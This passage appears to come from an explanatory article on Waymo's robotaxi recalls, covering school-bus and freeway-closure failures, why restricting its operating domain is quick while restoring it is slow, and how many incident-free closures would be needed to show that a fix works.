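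Recalls also depend on someone noticing the failure. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record drivers who ignore its stop arm. A Waymo car that passed a bus without cameras might not have been cited, so a high count in Austin may partly reflect good enforcement. A new city could look safer than an old one just because it has fewer cameras. Publicity matters too. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation because of media reports, and a widely shared video drew attention to the traffic break on Interstate 280.

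The number of vehicles in a recall does not show how serious the problem is. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 Waymo systems, and the recalls of November 2026 cover 4,488 vehicles each. The number rose mainly because the fleet grew. Recall dates can also mislead. Waymo filed the 2025 recall in May, but it applied only to software older than a version released six months earlier, on November 7, 2024.

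### Why narrowing is quick and restoring is slow

Waymo narrowed its service within hours of the flood and a day after the May freeway failures. It then took 37 days to start driving on freeways again, and about ten weeks to start returning to those in the Bay Area.

Narrowing an operational design domain (ODD) takes less new evidence than widening it, because evidence for a wide ODD usually also covers a narrower one. If a company has shown that its cars are safe on city streets and freeways, it can stop using freeways without new tests of how the cars drive on city streets. It only has to make sure that they stay within the new limit and can finish trips already under way. To restore freeways, it has to show that the cars are safe there even though its own record now contradicts that claim, and its earlier freeway miles were driven with software it has since replaced.

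Narrowing the operating domain also has drawbacks. Nobody can map a flood in advance, so Waymo had to exclude all the times and places where one was more likely. If storms threaten a road for 100 hours a year but flood it for only two, the restriction closes it to the cars for 50 times as long as necessary. Keeping the cars off freeways moves some trips onto surface streets, where human drivers' fatal crash rate is more than twice as high as on freeways. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its cars show the same difference, so the overall safety benefit of the freeway suspension is uncertain, though the benefit to road workers is clear.

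Some conditions are hard to exclude. School buses can appear on almost any street, but they run at predictable times. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools during pick-up and drop-off, and told Reuters that the company had refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Waymo relied on the software fix instead. A few hours' pause each school day would have removed most of the risk while its engineers checked whether the fix worked, but Waymo would have lost some of the day's busiest periods. Blackouts come without warning, so an operator can only suspend service after one has begun.

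The main difficulty in restoring a service is that a few months without incidents are weak evidence that a fix worked. Waymo's cars entered freeway closures on three dates in the first six months of public freeway service, or about one every two months. The fix reached the whole fleet on June 29, and the next incident in the recall was on October 1. If the fix had done nothing and the cars had driven on freeways as much as before, there would still have been a 22% chance of three months without an incident. The chance is more than a third if we count only from late July, when cars began returning to Bay Area freeways.

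California has not said how much evidence it wants this time. According to Potter, the DMV expects Waymo to prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Counting closures would measure this better than counting miles, because most freeway miles contain no closure. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the cars wrongly enter no more than one closure in a thousand would take about 3,000 closures without a mistake, or 60 nights if the test cars met 50 a night.

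Those 3,000 would need to include enough of each kind of closure. If ramp signs, cones and patrol cars each required separate proof, the total would rise to 9,000, and rolling roadblocks would take longest to collect because they are much rarer than roadworks. Waymo could stage some on a test track or simulate them. Even a limit of one failure in a thousand might not satisfy the department, since a fleet that met 100 closures a night would, at that rate, drive into one about every ten nights.
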